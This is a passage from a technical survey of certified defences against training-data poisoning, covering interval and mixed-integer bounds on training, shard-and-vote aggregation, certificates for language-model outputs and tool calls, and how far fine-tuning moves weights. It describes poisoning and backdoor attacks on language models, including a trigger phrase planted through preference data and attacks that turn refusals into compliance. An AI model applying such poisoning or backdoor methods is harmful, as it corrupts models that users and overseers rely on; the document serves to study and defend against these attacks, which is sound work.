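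For MNIST, the adversary could flip labels but not change images. The researchers reduced each image to 32 numbers with a method that doesn't use labels, then trained a classifier on those numbers. For a small number of flips, Abstract Gradient Training certified higher accuracy than Rosenfeld and colleagues' label-noise method. But an ensemble of 3,000 models, each trained on its own part of the data and voting on the answer, did at least as well in every setting compared. The ensemble needs 3,000 times the storage of a single model and a different way of training, whereas Abstract Gradient Training analyses one ordinary model.

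The retinal test resembles a realistic fine-tuning job. The researchers trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest condition, drusen (deposits under the retina). They then fine-tuned it on a mixture that included drusen scans someone might have tampered with, 3,000 in each batch of 6,000. If the adversary could flip labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 drusen scans per batch (20%) had false labels. Beyond that point, the certificate no longer guarantees that fine-tuning improved accuracy. If the adversary could instead change the images, a shift of 0.02 in about 500 scans was enough to remove that guarantee.

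Guarantees were weaker against backdoor attacks, in which the adversary can also change the test image. Allowing a shift of 0.009 in the test image brought certified accuracy below 50% even with no altered training data, so the limit came from the network's sensitivity to its inputs, or from loose bounds on that sensitivity, rather than from poisoning.

The steering network was the largest of the four, with four convolutional layers and fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five driving videos, then fine-tuned the fully connected layers on a sixth, which had difficult lighting and recorded steering angles that someone might have altered. Fine-tuning improved the network's predictions on the new video. The guaranteed error rose with the number of altered angles, and how quickly it rose depended strongly on the size of each alteration.

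Classification is harder to certify than predictions of this kind, because flipping a label is a large change. In a test on points in a plane, five flipped labels per batch widened the bounds about as much as small shifts to 200 points. Sosnin and colleagues also found that the guarantees were weaker with more than two classes, because the intervals for the usual loss function are especially loose.

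The researchers tested how tight the bounds were by attacking the training data. When they altered 2,000 electricity records per batch to push chosen weights as far as possible, the weights stayed close to their normal path and well inside the bounds. A second attack, which tried to stop the network from learning one particular record, also stayed far from the limits. These attacks were simple, and a better one might get closer, but the one-weight example shows that much of the gap can come from the bounding method itself.

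### FullCert and changes to every example

FullCert uses the same kind of box with plain interval propagation, but its adversary can shift every feature of every training example and of the test example by up to ε. Theadversary cannot change the labels, which are assumed to be correct.

Lorenz and colleagues tested it on small three-layer networks. On Two-Moons, a standard toy dataset of points in a plane that form two interlocking half circles, the network was provably right on 75% of test points with 1,000 training points and ε = 0.001. On telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 9,831 training images and ε = 0.0001, certified accuracy was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest change to a pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image is 39 times this ε.

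Certified accuracy rose when the researchers first trained the network on 100 examples that the adversary couldn't tamper with. The certified training then started from a better model and had less left to do.

Lorenz and colleagues recommend few updates and a small learning rate based on their analysis, but a smaller learning rate usually requires more updates. In the one-weight example, ten updates at a learning rate of 0.5 multiply any existing width by 58, while 100 updates at 0.05 multiply it by 132. The experiments also suggest that the number of updates matters more than the learning rate. On Two-Moons with ε = 0.01, certified accuracy was 71% at a learning rate of 0.01 and 75% at a learning rate of 1. Lorenz and colleagues think the higher rate did better because training needed fewer updates.

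They also point out that their software doesn't round numbers in a provably safe direction, though they expect the effect to be negligible.

### Solving each update exactly

The box grows too fast because the interval calculation treats the two appearances of θ as independent. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) keeps them linked by writing one whole update as a set of constraints, which cover the permitted data, the network's output, the loss, the gradients and the subtraction. A solver then finds the lowest and highest values of each weight that satisfy all the constraints.

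The constraints include products of two unknowns, because both the weights and the values they multiply can vary. Each ReLU adds a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive. The result is a mixed-integer bilinear program, which can take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Every update requires solving two of these programs per weight.

In the one-weight example, this method returns the exact interval [0.5625, 0.9375] after the second update and stays exact. On larger networks it still loses some information, because it stores its results as a box after each update. If two weights always rise and fall together, the box also contains models in which one is high and the other low. But the box can now shrink, and Lorenz and colleagues saw no divergence in their experiments.

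The table shows the three methods' average certified accuracy on Two-Moons. The network had 102 weights, and all 100 training points could shift by up to ε.

| ε | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

For small shifts, the simpler methods do just as well. The exact updates help when the adversary is stronger and make the results much more consistent between runs. On a 30-feature dataset of breast cancer diagnoses, MIBP-Cert certified 94% at ε = 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. At ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%.

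This precision takes a lot of computing time. At the smallest ε, one pass through the 100 points took 19 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. The time also rises steeply with network size. At ε = 0.01, the first pass took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 weights and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. A stronger adversary makes the search harder too. With batches of 100, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of cases the solver examined in the first two updates from 116 to 174,552.

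The constraints can also describe flaws in the data that no attacker caused. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 adults over 50 to predict how often people visit a doctor. Some respondents had skipped questions about their mental health. They proved that no answers to those questions would have changed 98.6% of the model's predictions. When they assumed instead that people might have rated their mental health one level too high, 91.5% of the predictions were provably unaffected. The model was right only 56% of the time, so many of the predictions proven unaffected were still wrong.

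Sosnin and colleagues describe several compromises between encoding a single update exactly and encoding the whole training run exactly. One is to encode the last few updates together, starting from a box computed earlier, which preserves the relations between weights for longer. Another is to let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values and replace the products with linear limits, which gives a linear program that computers can solve efficiently. This lets the adversary half-alter twice as many examples, so the bounds are looser but still sound.

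### An exact answer for the whole training run

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) presents the first certification method for ordinary gradient-based training that is both sound and complete. The method puts the adversary's choices, every training update and the final test into one optimisation problem, without rounding the set of possible weights up to a box between updates. An altered example stays the same each time training uses it, so the adversary's budget applies to the whole dataset.

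The solver records the most damaging attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

The experiments used linear models with a single layer and allowed one hour of computing on eight processor threads. The datasets had 80 to 320 training examples:

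- On 100 points from the half-moon problem, with nine features calculated from each point's position, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it ran out of time and gave only a limit.
- On 80 measurements of iris flowers, the adversary could replace eight examples with arbitrary ones from a bounded range. Training took 16 updates.
- On 320 records of diabetes patients, the adversary could shift 50 of the labels by up to 0.5. The worst attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

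A limit of five flipped labels is not far beyond what brute force can check. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to flip six. The method includes a shortcut that retrains the model on many altered datasets in parallel, and for up to about four flips this can settle the question by trying every combination. Brute force can't handle arbitrary replacements because there are infinitely many.

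Even so, the looser methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting tested, which shows how much they miss. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each altered example has far more influence than in a batch of 10,000.

### What has to stay fixed

Like Abstract Gradient Training, the other methods in this group certify one training recipe, with fixed starting weights, order of examples and hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate and batch size). An altered example keeps the original's place in the order. In practice, a certificate applies to one random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

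The certificate holds even if the adversary knows the seed and every setting, watches the weights change and chooses alterations in response. A developer who runs the training can therefore meet the assumptions by recording both. Changing the seed produces a different model, which needs its own certificate.

When somebody else runs the training, the assumption about starting weights is usually the easiest to keep, because anyone who fine-tunes a published checkpoint starts from the same weights. Low-rank adapters normally start with some random values, but the box could start wide enough to include them.

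The order of the examples is a bigger problem. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and trains on one example at a time, with labels 0 and 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. The weight ends at 1 if the label 0 comes first and at 0.5 if the label 2 comes first. A certificate can cover every order by using the most extreme gradients in the whole dataset instead of those in each batch, but this makes the box grow faster.

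The hyperparameters matter most. In the first worked example, doubling the learning rate to 1 gives a first box of [0.75, 1.25], which doesn't overlap with the certified box of [0.375, 0.625]. Sosnin and colleagues say their framework could relax all three assumptions, but with more computation and looser bounds. For example, allowing a range of learning rates would widen the box at every update.

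The guarantee against arbitrary replacements depends on clipping, which a fine-tuner can switch off. Without clipping, one extreme training example can move the weights outside any bounds the developer computed.

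## Training on separate shards and taking a vote

Abstract Gradient Training has to track every update, so its bounds loosen as training goes on. Other researchers avoid analysing training by splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each one, and taking a vote among the models' predictions. A poisoned example can then affect only the models trained on it, regardless of their size or how long they are trained.

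### One shard, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the simplest version. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a shard based only on that example's content. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the total by the number of shards and takes the remainder as the shard number. If the rule used positions in the dataset instead, inserting one example at the start could move all the others to different shards. The developer trains one classifier on each shard, and the final prediction is the class with the most votes.

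Adding or removing one training example changes one shard, and therefore at most one vote. The proof assumes that the adversary can turn this vote into anything. The most damaging choice is to move it from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After k changes the lead has fallen by at most 2k, so a prediction survives k changes if

lead ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 50 models cast 31 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other classes. The lead is 19, so the prediction stays the same after any nine additions or removals of training examples. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different shard.

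The proof also requires training to be repeatable, because retraining on an unchanged shard could otherwise change that model's vote. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seed. Apart from that, the developer can use any network and any training method, and the adversary can add examples of any kind.

Even when the vote is unanimous, the prediction is guaranteed only against changes to about half of the shards. Using more shards raises the number that can be changed but leaves each model with less training data.

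### What the first version certified

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with half of the test images still provably classified correctly.

| Dataset | Shards | Examples per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
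| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

On MNIST with 3,000 shards, each model classified only half the images correctly, but their vote was correct on 93%. On the harder datasets, the extra shards weakened the models so much that the certificates got worse.

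Levine and Feizi also built a version for an adversary who can only flip labels. Each model first learns from all the images without their labels, then trains on the labels in its own shard. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test images were provably correct even with 392 flipped labels. By the same measure, Rosenfeld and colleagues' earlier label-noise method tolerated 175.

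### Getting more from the votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the training sets overlap. For example, instead of cutting the data into 50 shards, a developer can cut it into 800 small parts and train 800 models on 16 parts each. Each model still trains on one fiftieth of the data, and each example is still used to train one fiftieth of the models.

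The certificate improves because the developer knows which 16 models share an example. Suppose 10 of them vote for the winner, 4 for other classes and 2 already for the runner-up. Changing the example can cut the lead by at most 2 × 10 + 4 = 24 votes. With separate shards, the proof has to allow for the worst case of 32 votes on this scale. Certified accuracy rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, but training took 16 or more times as much computation in typical settings.

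*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) achieves a similar improvement without training more models. If a model voted for neither of the two leading classes, a plain vote ignores how it scored them. The paper's method adds a second round in which every model votes for one of those two, using the scores it has already computed.

Suppose 11 models cast 5 votes for "cat", 4 for "dog", 1 for "horse" and 1 for "ship". Changing one vote from "cat" to "dog" would change the winner. If the "horse" and "ship" models both score "cat" above "dog", a second round between those two is 7 to 4, and "cat" still wins after any single change. The proof also has to rule out attacks on the first round, such as eliminating the winner or bringing in a weaker opponent, but one change can do neither in this example.

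The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST and about 3 on the other two datasets. Rezaei and colleagues got much larger gains on CIFAR-10 by also training 32 models on each of the 50 shards and averaging their scores before the vote. They certified 48% accuracy against 20 changes, compared with 20% for overlapping training sets with the same number of models. Most of the gain came from the averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points.

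These certificates treat each test image separately. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, instead ask how many predictions one poisoned dataset could change at once. They write this as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each shard. Solving it for a whole test set is slow, so they split the test images into small groups and add up the worst case for each group. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, this raised certified accuracy against ten changes from 47% to 51%.

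Chen and colleagues also show that certified accuracy depends on how the data is split. In ordinary bagging, each model trains on a random sample, so some examples appear in several samples. With 50 samples of CIFAR-10, an adversary needed five well-chosen examples to reach more than half of the models, and the certified accuracy was zero. When a fixed rule split the data into separate shards, certified accuracy against five changes was 61%.

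### When the output is text

A language model chooses one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why this dependence makes certificates for classifiers inadequate for text generation. Suppose a model's instructions for a chemistry experiment begin with "Add 2.3g", and a developer certifies each token separately. If poisoning changes "Add" to "Pipette", the models choose the next token after "Pipette", so the certificate for choosing "2.3g" after "Add" no longer applies.

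Ghitu and Wicker have the models vote on every token. Each model receives the prompt and the text the group has agreed on so far. The certificate for a whole response is the smallest of its tokens' certificates. If the adversary's budget is too small to change any of these votes, the first token stays the same. The models then vote on the second token after the same text as before, so it stays the same too, and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

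They call this guarantee stability, meaning that no token changes. Stability is often stricter than necessary, since a response that starts with "To clean the counter" can be as harmless as one that starts with "You should clean". Their second guarantee, validity, requires only that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful output, such as an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia.

To check a harmful phrase, the developer takes each token in turn, gives every model the prompt and the part of the phrase before that token, and counts how many votes the adversary would have to change to make the token win. The adversary needs every token to win to produce the phrase, so blocking one token blocks the phrase. The check covers only those exact words at the start of a response, not a paraphrase or the same words after a different opening.

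Validity can survive many more changes than stability. Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for token A, 7 for token B and 1 for a harmful token C:

- Moving two votes from A to B leaves A ahead by 10 to 9. Moving a third puts B ahead by 10 to 9, so three changed shards can break stability.
- To put C first, the adversary has to overtake both A and B. Six changes give C 7 votes and leave 13 for the others, so at least one of them also has 7 or more. C can then win only on a tie-break. With seven changes, C has 8 votes and the others can have 6 each, so C wins outright.

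Ghitu and Wicker call their method for counting these changes Targeted Partition Aggregation. The formula printed in the paper includes the votes the target already has. If A leads the target C by 300 votes to 200, the formula gives about 250 changes, although 51 are enough. If their software uses the same formula, the validity results are too high wherever the harmful output already had some votes.

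### Five hundred adapters for tool calls

One experiment tested whether poisoning could make an AI agent call the wrong software tool. Ghitu and Wicker selected 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools and divided them into 500 shards of 100. They trained a low-rank adapter on each shard, starting from the same 1-billion-weight model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Training took less than two hours on a single GPU. They counted any valid tool call other than the correct one as harmful.

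| Training | Calls the correct tool | Median number of changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| Adapters in the last three layers | 54% | 163 |
| Adapters in all layers | 67% | 249 |

With 500 shards, the highest possible radius is 250. A median radius of 249 means an adversary would have to add or remove about 0.5% of the training examples to change a typical tool call. Replacing an example counts as two changes, so 125 replacements could be enough.

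If the figure is right, nearly all 500 adapters agreed on at least half of the calls. But agreement doesn't show that the training worked. Five hundred copies of the untrained model would always agree, giving the highest possible radius with only 40% accuracy. The certificate protects wrong calls as well as right ones. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare the vote with a single adapter trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

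Running all the adapters in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per query, compared with 0.3 seconds for the untrained model. Adapting only the last three layers made this about six times faster, because the adapters could share the computation for the earlier layers. A developer with enough GPUs could also run the adapters in parallel, but every adapter would have to finish each token before any could start the next.

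### Twenty shards of preference data

In the other main experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained models to be helpful and harmless. They used Anthropic's public preference dataset, which contains pairs of responses labeled to show which one people preferred. They divided the dataset into 20 shards and trained adapters for OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, which have roughly 1, 2 and 4 billion weights.

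The table shows the average number of tokens certified against one, five or nine changes to the data. The stability figures use run-off votes. The validity figures use the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe response to each prompt as the harmful text.

| Model | Stable tokens: 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes | Harmful tokens blocked: 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
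| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |

Eight tokens are about six words, so the stability guarantee covers little more than the opening of a response, even against a single change. The opening still matters because many attacks work by changing "Sorry, I cannot help" into "Sure, I can help". With run-off votes, the first token was provably stable for at least 90% of prompts against five changes, but for only 42% to 62% against nine.

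Ghitu and Wicker also certified prompts in groups of 100, and report that at least 21 harmful tokens were blocked on average against nine changes. These collective results look too high. For Gemma2-2B, the separate certificates fail on 34% of first tokens against seven changes. By our arithmetic, an adversary who picked nine of the 20 shards at random could force the harmful token in each of these cases more than half the time. Some choice of nine shards would therefore succeed on at least 17% of all prompts. The collective certificate limits this to 4.5%, which can't be right if both figures describe the same prompts. The printed optimisation problem may explain the difference, because it lets the adversary gain only from shards that already vote for the harmful token. According to the proof, those are the shards the adversary can't use.

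Voting on five tokens at a time reduced the computation needed for validity and gave similar guarantees. Later phrases in a response were often easier to certify because the models tended to default to the same stock refusal. Ghitu and Wicker think having little data per shard makes these refusals more common. A high certificate may therefore partly reflect models that have learned to give uninformative responses.

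They also tested a real attack that altered about 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger phrase. This is far more tampering than the certificates can cover, since it reaches every shard, but the vote still helped in every case. For OLMo-1B, the attack's success rate fell from 49% with a single model to 6% with the vote. Each model in the vote had trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so part of the improvement may have come from the shorter training, which leaves a model less time to learn anything, including the attack.

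### The cost of small shards

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how splitting the training data affects accuracy on a larger image task, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network was 52.5% accurate. Voting lowered accuracy to 35.9% with three shards and 18.3% with 16. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models withstands at most eight changes to the 1.28 million examples.

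Wang and Feizi made each network narrower to suit its smaller dataset, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network. But the vote was only moderately better than its members, which averaged 10.9%. They conclude that a developer should find out how many examples one model needs to reach acceptable accuracy, then divide the size of the dataset by that number to estimate how many shards the dataset can support.

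Starting from a pre-trained model reduces the number of examples needed, which is how Ghitu and Wicker could use shards of only 100.

### How much poison any learner can tolerate

The same ratio may limit every possible defence. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input accurately, then no learner can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples, the limit for a dataset of 50,000 is that constant times 50.

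Suppose the input has different correct answers in two possible worlds, and the data in these worlds differ in only 1% of examples. A learner needs roughly 100 examples before it is likely to see one that differs between the worlds. An adversary who can alter 1% of the training set can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other, and then no learner can tell which answer is right. When informative examples are rarer, a learner needs more data and an adversary has to alter fewer examples.

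Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in three settings. In the easiest, the learner can already sort inputs into the right groups and only has to learn each group's label. In the hardest, every input has an unrelated label that the learner must memorise. In the third, each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud of points. The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, such as one that always gives the same answer and happens to be right.

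If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence. Dividing N examples into shards of n gives N/n models that are each fairly accurate, and their vote tolerates a number of changes proportional to N/n. Further improvement would have to come from learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically altered copies of the images, which helps a model learn from fewer originals. At similar accuracy, the vote tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs.

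Later theory supports the same scaling. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who sees the test example and alters a share η of the training data. The results depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the learner's available rules can label in every possible way. Steve Hanneke and others proved in 2022 that if one of those rules is always right, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is about dη. If no rule is perfect, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the learner's error can exceed the best rule's by about √(dη).

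Without poisoning, the corresponding errors for n examples are about d/n and √(d/n). Altering a share η of the data therefore leaves about the same error as training on 1/η clean examples. With 1% altered, a million examples give about the same error as 100 clean ones. This agrees with the conjecture, but applies only to the hardest data for each set of rules, while the conjecture covers every input in every task.

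Hanneke and others also found that a learner without randomness can fail almost completely when labels are noisy. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss and the training set contains 10,000 tosses. Heads and tails usually differ by no more than 200, so an adversary who knows the test answer can alter about 100 tosses and make the majority wrong. A learner that follows the majority is then wrong nearly every time, although guessing would be right half the time. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a suitable randomized learner avoids this, even if the adversary sees its random choices in advance. Partition aggregation has this weakness because it uses fixed seeds. Its certificates still hold, but votes on such inputs are often too close to certify.

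The conjecture concerns attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the strength of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because poisoned data that changes one prediction may not change another. Collective certificates use the same fact.

### A guarantee about votes, not weights

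The proof for a vote assumes that one poisoned example can change a model arbitrarily, and relies on the other models to outvote that model. It doesn't bound any model's weights, so the method provides no set V of reachable weights to compare with a safe region. The guarantee covers only the vote, so a developer loses it by publishing just one of the models, averaging their weights or training a single new model to imitate the vote.

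The vote also can't correct a fault that all the models share. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used to train the adapters, so they assume the starting model is clean. If it contains a backdoor, all 500 adapters may inherit it and vote for the attacker's output. Also covering the original training data would mean splitting that data and pre-training a separate language model on each shard.

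As with projection and added noise, someone who downloads the adapters can skip the vote, and someone who supplies all the fine-tuning data can poison every shard.

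## Whether limited fine-tuning fits inside a certified limit

The certificates so far depend on a limit on either how far the weights can move or how many training examples an adversary can alter. People usually call fine-tuning limited for other reasons, such as a small dataset, a few hundred steps or a small computing bill. Anyone who wants to guarantee something about fine-tuned models has to translate those limits into ones that a proof can use.

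The table lists six possible limits. A provider that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers can enforce all of them, but nobody can once a developer has published the weights.

| Limit on | How a provider could enforce it | Certificate that would apply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight change | Scale back any change that is too long | Certified radius from noise on the weights | A radius long enough for useful training |
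| Range of each weight | Project the weights back into a box | Safe weight box | Tight bounds for every layer of a large model |
| Adapter rank | Fix the shape of the adapter | None by itself | A limit on the size of the adapter's numbers |
| Number of steps | Stop the training | Clipping bound, combined with a radius or box | A limit on the size of each step |
| Number of examples | Reject larger datasets | Poisoning certificate that allows for every example being hostile | A trusted part of the dataset |
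| Computing cost | Cap the customer's spending | Proven minimum cost of an attack | A proof that no cheaper attack exists |

### A trusted dataset and a stranger's dataset

A poisoning certificate covers datasets that differ from a trusted one in at most k examples. Someone who fine-tunes a published model may choose every example, so k has to equal the size of the whole dataset.

At that budget, a vote over shards guarantees nothing, and neither does differential privacy unless the model hardly learns from its training data. Abstract Gradient Training still bounds the weights, but the bound no longer depends on the data. If training clips each gradient entry to between −κ and κ, the average gradient can be as high as κ or as low as −κ in each entry. The weight box then grows by ακ in both directions at every update, regardless of the network or the examples.

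A provider could recover part of the guarantee by mixing in its own examples. If each batch holds 900 of the provider's examples and 100 of the customer's, then k is 100, and the customer's data can contribute at most 0.1κ to any entry of the average gradient. But the customer's task also gets only a tenth of the weight in training. Even 100 customer examples per batch may be too many to certify. In the retinal-scan experiment, fine-tuning was no longer guaranteed to improve accuracy once about 10% of each batch could have false labels.

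### How far clipped training can move the weights

A simpler bound needs no analysis of the network at all. Suppose the provider shortens every batch gradient to a length of at most C before using it. A plain gradient step with learning rate α then moves the weights by at most αC. The distance between the start and the end of training can't exceed the sum of the steps, so after T steps

‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖ ≤ α₁C + α₂C + … + α(T)C

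This holds for any examples, in any order, with any loss function, even if the customer watches the weights change and chooses each batch in response. The ball with this radius around the original weights therefore contains every reachable model, and it is the simplest choice for the set V.

By our arithmetic, 100 plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with gradients clipped at 1, move the weights by at most 0.001. This is within the 0.0038 radius at which the noise-based guarantee for Qwen2.5-7B falls to 50%. Under the assumptions of that example, the model's average safety score under noise would stay at or above 83%, whatever data the customer supplied.

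But the model learns almost nothing from training this restricted. A plain gradient step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If that length stays near 1, the 100 steps lower the loss by about 0.001 in total, while a small language model such as GPT-2 has a loss of around 3. The changes are also too small to store in a common 16-bit format. One step, spread over 7.6 billion weights, moves a typical weight by about 0.0000000001, roughly a millionth of the smallest change the format can record in a weight of 0.02.

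Developers seldom train language models with plain steps. Most use Adam or a variant of it, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient. This makes Adam move each weight by about the learning rate, as Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, points out. For 7.6 billion weights, a single Adam step at the same learning rate can therefore have a length of

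0.00001 × √7,600,000,000 ≈ 0.87

That is about 870 times the limit for all 100 plain steps together and about 230 times the certified radius. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because Adam rescales whatever gradients it receives.

With its usual settings, Adam cannot move a weight by more than about 7.3 times the learning rate in one step, whatever the gradients, leaving aside weight decay (an optional shrinking of all the weights). After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, every weight is therefore within 0.0073 of its starting value. This weight box is valid for every dataset, but it contains random changes of 0.006 per weight, which were enough to cut Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero. No sound method could therefore certify the model's coding ability over the whole box.

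### How far real fine-tuning moves the weights

Actual training runs rarely reach these worst cases. The table gives the total length of the weight change that researchers measured in some runs.

| Training | Length |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1 step, all weights | 0.000013 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 steps, low-rank adapter | 0.000014 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 steps, all weights | 0.0035 |
| Altair-Nidhogg, full fine-tuning run | 6.3 |
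| Pythia-2.8B to Dolly | 9.7 |
| BLOOM-560M to BLOOMZ | 19.2 |

The Qwen figures come from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which describes a method for detecting unannounced changes to commercial models. The figures are at the low end because training used one example per step, a learning rate of 0.000001 and 16-bit weights, which lose small changes to rounding. The method could still reliably detect a single step of fine-tuning from a model's output probabilities.

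The longer changes are roughly 1,700 to 5,000 times the certified radius, though that radius belongs to a different model. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), the original weights had a length of 1,427, and fine-tuning changed them by 0.4% of that. Ten fine-tuned versions of that model were 6.5 to 7.8 apart from each other, about as far as the measured run moved from the original weights. The last two rows come from *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), which counts only the main weight tables and puts both changes at no more than 8% of the original length.

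Shiromani measured the training stages of several released models in the same relative terms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, moved the weights by about 0.01% to 0.1% of their total length. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers moved Olmo-3-7B's weights by 15% to 16%. These are a developer's own training runs, which are much larger than most customers' jobs. But if a typical weight in Qwen2.5-7B is about 0.02, the model's certified radius is about two millionths of the total length. Even a DPO change at the bottom of the range would be about 46 times that radius.

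The distance that fine-tuning moves a model's weights can be predictable. Shiromani repeated the published DPO recipe for a 1-billion-weight model with two different data orders, and both runs ended at a distance from the starting weights within 1% of the released model's. A provider could use such measurements to choose a limit, but they don't bound how far a hostile dataset could move the weights under the same recipe.

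Length alone is also a weak indicator of how much a model's behaviour changes. The DPO change to that 1-billion-weight model affected its predictions 1,452 times as much as a random change of the same length, on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. That measure grows with the square of the length, so a random change would have to be about 38 times as long to have the same effect. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a model can withstand.

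Random changes can also do great damage. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, replaced a post-training update with a random one of the same size, which cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 60% to 5%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that several chat models stayed safe when their weights moved far in the direction of their original safety training, but quickly became unsafe when the weights moved in directions obtained from harmful fine-tuning. A certificate that limits only the length of a weight change has to allow for the most damaging direction, so its radius can be tiny even if longer changes are harmless in most directions.

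### Boxes, adapters and small datasets

A weight box suits Adam better than a ball does, because Adam moves all the weights by similar amounts.

But choosing the width of the box is hard. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, compared two language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its weight table. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports much larger changes from full fine-tuning of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on school mathematics. Between 15% and 31% of the weights moved by more than 0.000001, and the average change was 13% to 26% of a weight's original size. But weights near zero can dominate that average, since a weight of 0.00001 that moves by 0.00001 has changed by 100%. If a provider set each interval as a fixed percentage of the weight, the smallest weights could hardly move.

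The certified boxes so far cover small networks or a single layer on top of a frozen language model. A provider could apply the single-layer kind today by letting customers train only that layer.

A rank limit is easy to enforce, but it leaves the size of the change open. For an adapter with thin tables A and B, *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) gives the average squared change in a weight, under simple assumptions, as roughly

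rank × (average squared entry of A) × (average squared entry of B)

Making every entry of both tables ten times larger makes the change 100 times larger at the same rank.

In practice, adapters move a model less than full fine-tuning does. In Verma's comparison, full training moved a 14-billion-weight model about seven times as far, relative to its size, as adapter training moved a 32-billion-weight one. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in length as well as model size. *NormTune* (2026) reports that even adapters with an unusually high rank of 256 produced substantially smaller changes than full fine-tuning.

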